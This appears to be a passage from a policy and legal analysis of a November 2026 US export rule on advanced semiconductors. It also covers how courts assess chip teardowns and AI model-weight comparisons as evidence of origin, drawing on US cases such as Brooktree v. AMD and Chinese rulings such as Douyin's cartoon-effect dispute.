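BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement. According to Morrison Foerster, it restores the earlier requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States or with an ultimate parent there are exempt from the requirement for these five countries if the seller reports the transaction.

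For foundries, the main change is that BIS no longer accepts a transistor count from the foundry or the packager to overcome the presumption if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is based in group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in one of the five added countries. Only the designer's own route remains, and it depends on approval or authorisation. These details come from 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a Korean technology newspaper.

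| Where the designer and its parent are based | What a foundry could rely on before | What it can rely on now |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan or group A:1 or A:5 | Designer's figures or a transistor count | The same |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | A transistor count, or the figures of an approved designer | Only the figures of an approved designer |
| China | A transistor count | Nothing, so it needs a licence |

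The last row follows from the November change together with the January 2025 criteria, which bar Chinese-owned designers from approval. Previously, a foundry could ship a small phone processor that a Chinese company had designed for a 7 nm process on the basis of its transistor count. Now the foundry would need a licence, even if nobody suspects a link to AI or Huawei.

This probably explains why TSMC has reportedly paused some shipments to Chinese designers. The November limit on relying on customers' specifications probably matters less, because BIS had already ruled out most such reliance in January 2025.

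### Cost and overreach

BIS's figures suggest a modest burden. In January 2025 it expected 375 more licence applications a year, plus 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total. That is under 14 minutes per submission, which might be enough to fill in a form but surely not to investigate who owns a customer. BIS argued that it had kept the cost low by putting the duty on the few foundries able to make such chips, and that designers in Taiwan and allied countries provide the vast majority of those foundries' revenue.

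The November change shifts more of the cost to companies that BIS already trusts. Six of its 24 approved packagers are Korean, including Samsung, and 이 reports fears that Korean foundries and packagers will lose business. 이 also reports that smaller designers without approved status had relied most on the packagers' counts. BIS no longer accepts those counts for these designers, although they are no less reliable than they were in October.

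Poor drafting has added to the uncertainty. For almost four weeks in early 2025, until BIS corrected it, the licence table for category 3A090 excluded 3A090.a, the part that the new presumption covered. Under one paragraph of the corrected text, foundries must still presume that certain chips with *fewer* than 30 billion transistors are restricted, although the rest of the rule makes clear that BIS meant chips with more. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's November statements about the legality of earlier data centre arrangements contestable, and advises affected companies to consider commenting by 19 January 2027.

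The case for the rule rests largely on how poorly detecting diversion after production has worked. In the Sophgo case, millions of dies reportedly reached Huawei before anyone outside the supply chain noticed. A presumption applies before the wafers are made. The argument seems strong for large dies, because a legitimate designer of a 600 mm² chip can reasonably expect to answer questions about it.

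The case for refusing transistor counts altogether is less clear. One account describes the aim as stopping Chinese companies from using disguised subsidiaries in Southeast Asia to order chips that stay under the limit. BIS's summary of the November rule gives no figure for how often this happens, so it is hard to say how many chips the change will keep from being diverted for each legitimate order it delays.

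The rule also does not remove the need for attribution, because a foundry now has to know who ultimately owns its customer. If a front company in Taiwan hid its Chinese owner well enough to pass the vetting form, it could count as an authorised designer and vouch for its own chips.

### No comparable duty for models

US export rules do not appear to impose a similar duty on anyone who hosts, sells or adapts an AI model. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest, by creating export category 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced models. If BIS had enforced the rule, officials might have needed to compare weights to show that a model found abroad contained controlled weights. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule removes the category.

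The same rule does newly require suppliers to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The threshold for significant computing power is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100 processors. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. A data centre operator may therefore need to know who owns its customer and what kind of system the customer is running, but not which model the customer started from.

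## Attribution findings in court

Officials can restrict a company's trade based on a laboratory finding that the company has had no chance to challenge. In a US court, the company's lawyers can dispute the laboratory's method and ask the judge to keep the result from the jury.

### What a judge asks about a method

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help to decide a disputed fact, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case.

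Judges usually assess reliability using factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. They ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs, whether other specialists have reviewed it, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant field accepts it. A method doesn't have to satisfy every factor. The Court expected lawyers to challenge weak but admissible evidence through cross-examination and their own witnesses.

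The accusation against Upstage would have had trouble meeting the fourth requirement. Cosine similarity is a reasonable way to compare weights, but Ko applied it to normalisation factors, where a high score is weak evidence of a shared origin. A judge could exclude the finding for that reason and still accept cosine similarity in general.

A court can also exclude a sound finding under the first requirement. If a company admits that it started from a published base model and argues only that the licence allowed it, expert proof of the model's origin does not help the jury decide anything still in dispute.

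### Applying the factors to chips and models

| Factor | Teardowns | Weight comparison | Output tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Inspectors searched four real chips for hidden changes, but naming a foundry from images has had no comparable test | Zeng and colleagues ran AWM and its rivals on the same 150 pairs of models | LeaFBench compares several tests on the same models, but not LLMPrint or the agreement test |
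| Error rate | Measured for altered cells down to 28 nm, apparently not for foundries | No false matches for AWM in 90 unrelated pairs, though these reuse only 20 models | Varies with the unrelated models chosen |
| Peer review | Academics publish their methods, while commercial laboratories sell most of their reports | AWM appeared at a major machine-learning conference | Researchers have published the methods and some of the code |
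| Standards | Laboratories rely on their own reference collections | Each team sets its own threshold | Each team sets its own threshold, and the operator can change the service during a test |
| Acceptance | Companies have long paid for teardowns in patent disputes | Researchers agree that weights keep a trace but disagree about measures such as REEF | TOPF's designers call its results supporting evidence, not proof |

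A judge would probably admit a careful teardown, even though error rates look like the method's weakest point. The Supreme Court held in *Kumho Tire* (1999) that judges may choose which factors to apply to a technical expert, and an opposing laboratory can cut open another specimen and repeat the measurement. The expert could much more easily defend the claim that two M1 pitches differ by 19 nm than the claim that only SMIC could have made the chip.

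Weight comparison probably fits the factors best. Both sides can run AWM on the same files in about 30 seconds and should get the same score. They would then argue about what the score means, probably focusing on the small number of unrelated models in AWM's test and any score near its threshold.

Output tests are harder to defend. The opposing expert cannot always repeat them, because the operator may have changed the model since the examiner queried it. The training-order test by Kuditipudi and colleagues may be the strongest candidate because its risk of a false match can be calculated, but the other side would surely ask to see the training data behind it.

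### Results without an expert

A party might also try to show the jury a program's printout, such as a report from Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, without calling an expert. Rule 702 does not obviously cover this because it governs what witnesses say, according to a paper in the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts changes to the federal rules.

To address this, the committee proposed a new Rule 707. According to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, machine-generated evidence would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if a witness giving the same opinion would. The draft exempts basic scientific instruments. A distance measured with an electron microscope might therefore be exempt, but the output of software that matches such distances to a foundry's process probably would not be.

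Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has stalled. The law firm Proskauer reports that public comment closed on 16 February 2026 and that in June the Standing Committee, which oversees all the federal court rules, sent the proposal back for revision and further study. Many lawyers worried about its scope. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee has scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules.

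For now, Rule 702 applies if an expert presents the comparison. Most parties will probably call an expert anyway, because a score of 81% raises questions that cannot be answered from a printout.

### Photographs of a copied layout

The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 gives the owner of a registered chip layout, or mask work, the exclusive right to reproduce it. The Federal Circuit's opinion in *Brooktree Corporation v. Advanced Micro Devices, Inc.* (1992) describes in detail how a jury weighed images of two chips under this law.

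Brooktree had registered the layouts of two chips that produced the colours on computer screens. A memory cell of ten transistors, repeated more than 6,000 times, covered about 80% of the chip. Brooktree accused AMD of copying that cell.

AMD had done its own teardown in 1986, when its designer, William Plants, opened a Brooktree chip, had it photographed and wrongly concluded that each cell had eight transistors. He spent about six months trying and failing to design an eight-transistor cell. Early in 1987 he examined the Brooktree chip again. At about the same time he switched to ten transistors in Brooktree's arrangement and, as he admitted, solved the problem within a week. Plants said the idea had come from a job candidate. The candidate never testified, and an AMD witness said he had died.

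Brooktree's expert, Richard Crisp, showed the jury a videotape of the two cells side by side and then overlaid, pausing it to point out the similarities. The jurors saw the tape four times. To answer the possible objection that all ten-transistor memory cells look alike, Crisp also showed electrically identical cells from other chips, whose layouts were different. These cells served the same purpose as unrelated models in a weight comparison. Plants himself agreed that the number of possible layouts was conceivably infinite.

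AMD's expert listed differences between the cells and in their wiring. Crisp attributed them mainly to AMD's finer manufacturing process and to the removal of some 45-degree angles from the layout. Plants had included such angles in his first version but removed them at the request of AMD's production engineers. AMD also argued that it could not have infringed because it had not copied the other 20% of the chip. The appeal judges disagreed, because copying an important part of a layout can be infringement and the law sets no fixed percentage.

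AMD's main defence was reverse engineering. The Act lets a competitor photograph and study a chip and use what it learns in an original layout of its own. Congress expected honest engineers to leave a "paper trail" of diagrams, trial layouts and simulations, and AMD had one, covering two and a half years of work that cost more than $3 million. The trial judge told the jurors to give such records great weight. But Brooktree pointed out that, for the memory cell, AMD's records documented only failures until AMD adopted Brooktree's layout. The jury found for Brooktree, and the appeal judges held that a reasonable jury could do so.

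The images showed that the layouts matched, and the records and testimony showed that AMD had studied Brooktree's chip and when the match appeared. Neither kind of evidence would have been as convincing alone. Upstage's training logs helped it because they covered how its model had started, which was the point in dispute. AMD's records also covered the disputed cell, but they did not show that AMD had arrived at the design independently.

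AMD sold the chip, so nobody in the case had to work out whose it was. With a chip like the Ascend 910B, a claimant would have to establish its origin before accusing anyone of copying.

The same trial also dealt with Brooktree's patents. The judge told jurors to compare AMD's chips with the wording of the patent claims, not with Brooktree's chips, so Brooktree's expert matched each element of the claims to a part of AMD's circuit. AMD replied that the claims required a current source and a voltage source, and that its chips never contained both at once. The expert answered that the patented circuit also used only one at a time, selected by a jumper, and the jury found infringement. A similarity score cannot replace this comparison with the claims, but a teardown can supply the circuit diagram for it.

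*Altera v. Clear Logic*, another dispute under the 1984 Act, reached the Ninth Circuit on appeal over how much of a layout the law protects. Clear Logic argued that Altera's arrangement of groups of transistors was only an idea. According to Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles, the jury had awarded Altera about $36 million. The judges upheld the verdict.

### China's revised rules on chip layouts

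On 3 August 2026 China published revised regulations on chip layouts, due to take effect on 15 October. They allow punitive damages and are the first systematic revision since 2001, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Revised Circuit Layout Design Regulations Cover Photonic and Quantum Integrated Circuits* (2026).

The definitions in *集成电路布图设计保护条例* (2026), issued by China's State Council (国务院), largely determine what a claimant has to prove. A layout is the three-dimensional arrangement of a chip's components and some or all of the wiring between them. Reproducing it means making that arrangement again, or making a chip that contains it. A photograph of the whole die would therefore help, but images of the separate layers, like Brooktree's, would be stronger evidence.

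The accused company can argue that it created the layout independently, or that it reverse engineered the claimant's chip and produced an original layout, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's 2026 IC Layout-Design Reform and Lessons for Brazil's IP Agenda*. The new rules also let third parties apply to have a registration revoked, so an accused company can attack the claimant's rights as well as its evidence.

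The National Law Review reported that a December 2024 draft would require applicants to declare which parts of their design are original. An examiner could use the declaration to decide where on the die to look, since a match between standard parts means little.

The definition of commercial use includes importing or selling a product that contains a chip with the protected layout. A claimant could therefore apparently pursue the seller of a phone without knowing who had ordered the chip inside it, which outside investigators could not establish in the Sophgo case.

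### Douyin's cartoon effect

Beijing courts have decided a dispute over a copied model. In June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, released an effect that turns a user's face into a cartoon character in real time. Seven weeks later B612, a camera app run by Yiruike, released a similar one. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan. A district court awarded it 1.5 million yuan plus 100,000 yuan in costs, and the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the ruling on 31 March 2025, according to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*.

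According to *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from a Beijing Communist Party office (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室), technical experts found that the two effects produced cartoons with the same overall style and similar details and flaws. They also found the models highly alike in structure, convolutional layer data (these layers scan an image for patterns), resolution and activation functions (simple formulas applied between layers).

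Yiruike said it had commissioned its effect from another company, which had developed it independently. The court required Yiruike to prove this, but Yiruike produced no adequate evidence of the research, the training data or the tuning. The court relied on this failure, the match between the models, and Yiruike's opportunity to access Douyin's effect.

The matching features vary in strength as evidence. Unrelated developers often choose the same resolution and activation functions, just as Upstage chose settings close to those of GLM-4.5. Shared flaws are much stronger evidence, as in the Llama3-V dispute. The convolutional layer data would be the strongest evidence if it means the learned weights, but rather weak if it means only the layer sizes. Neither account makes clear which is meant.

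Neither account mentions a similarity score, a threshold or an error rate, all of which an opponent would ask about in a US court. The pictures in China IP Law Update include a rough control, the results of a Baidu effect shown next to those of Douyin and Yiruike. The experts seem to have compared the two models directly, and neither account mentions a watermark or any published fingerprinting method.

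Douyin won under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause about honest business conduct. The court reasoned that Douyin had invested heavily in training the model, that the model's structure and parameters gave Douyin a competitive advantage, and that Yiruike had used them without permission. The court did not protect the model under copyright law. According to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, China's highest court included a case on AI model weights, apparently this one, in a September 2025 list meant to help lower courts apply the law consistently.

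The Beijing casebook cautions against applying the ruling too broadly. It says courts should accept similarity that comes from published techniques, lawful improvements or real differences in function.

### From copying to an unlawful act

Even if a claimant proves that one model derives from another, whether the developer broke the law depends on what the claimant owns and what it allowed others to do.

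| Legal ground | What a match helps to prove | What the claimant must also show | Likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of licence | The product contains the licensed weights | Which licence applied and which term the developer broke | The licence allowed the use |
| Copyright | The developer copied the weights | The weights are a protected work and the claimant owns the rights | No human author wrote the numbers |
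| Trade secret | The developer has the same weights | The weights were secret, the owner protected them, and the developer obtained or used them improperly | The owner published them, or the developer reached them lawfully |
| Unfair competition in China | The developer used the claimant's model | The claimant invested in it and gained an advantage, and the use was dishonest | The developer built its own model |

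Copyright is the least certain of these in the United States. US law protects original human expression, and an automatic training process sets the value of each weight. A developer can point to its choice of data and settings, but lawyers disagree about whether those choices make the weights its expression.

US trade-secret law protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and the law does not treat independent discovery or reverse engineering as improper. It could protect weights that a company keeps on its own servers, but a company that puts its weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download gives up this protection.

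Another Beijing case in the same casebook shows that licence terms can still matter after publication. A company had recorded 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech for training AI and released 200 hours of it under an open licence. It sued a second company that offered those 200 hours for download on its website. The court found no copyright, because the selection and arrangement of the recordings were not original, and no trade secret, because the owner had published them. But the owner won 100,000 yuan, plus 2,300 yuan in costs, for unfair competition, and the court treated compliance with the licence as an important test of whether the second company had behaved honestly. A Chinese court might well reason the same way about published model weights.

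New Chinese rules on trade secrets make it easier to establish liability from a match. They let the market regulator presume infringement if the accused company's information is substantially identical to the secret and the company had access to it, Mondaq reports. The company must then prove that it obtained or used the information lawfully. The Beijing court reasoned similarly in Douyin's case, so Chinese developers have good reason to keep their training logs.

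A claimant who can prove that one model was derived from another may still have only a minor legal claim. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to modify the model and sell the result if they keep the required notices. If Huawei did build Pangu Pro MoE from it, as Yoon and colleagues argued, Huawei's statement that it trained the model itself would be false, but the legal complaint might concern only missing notices.
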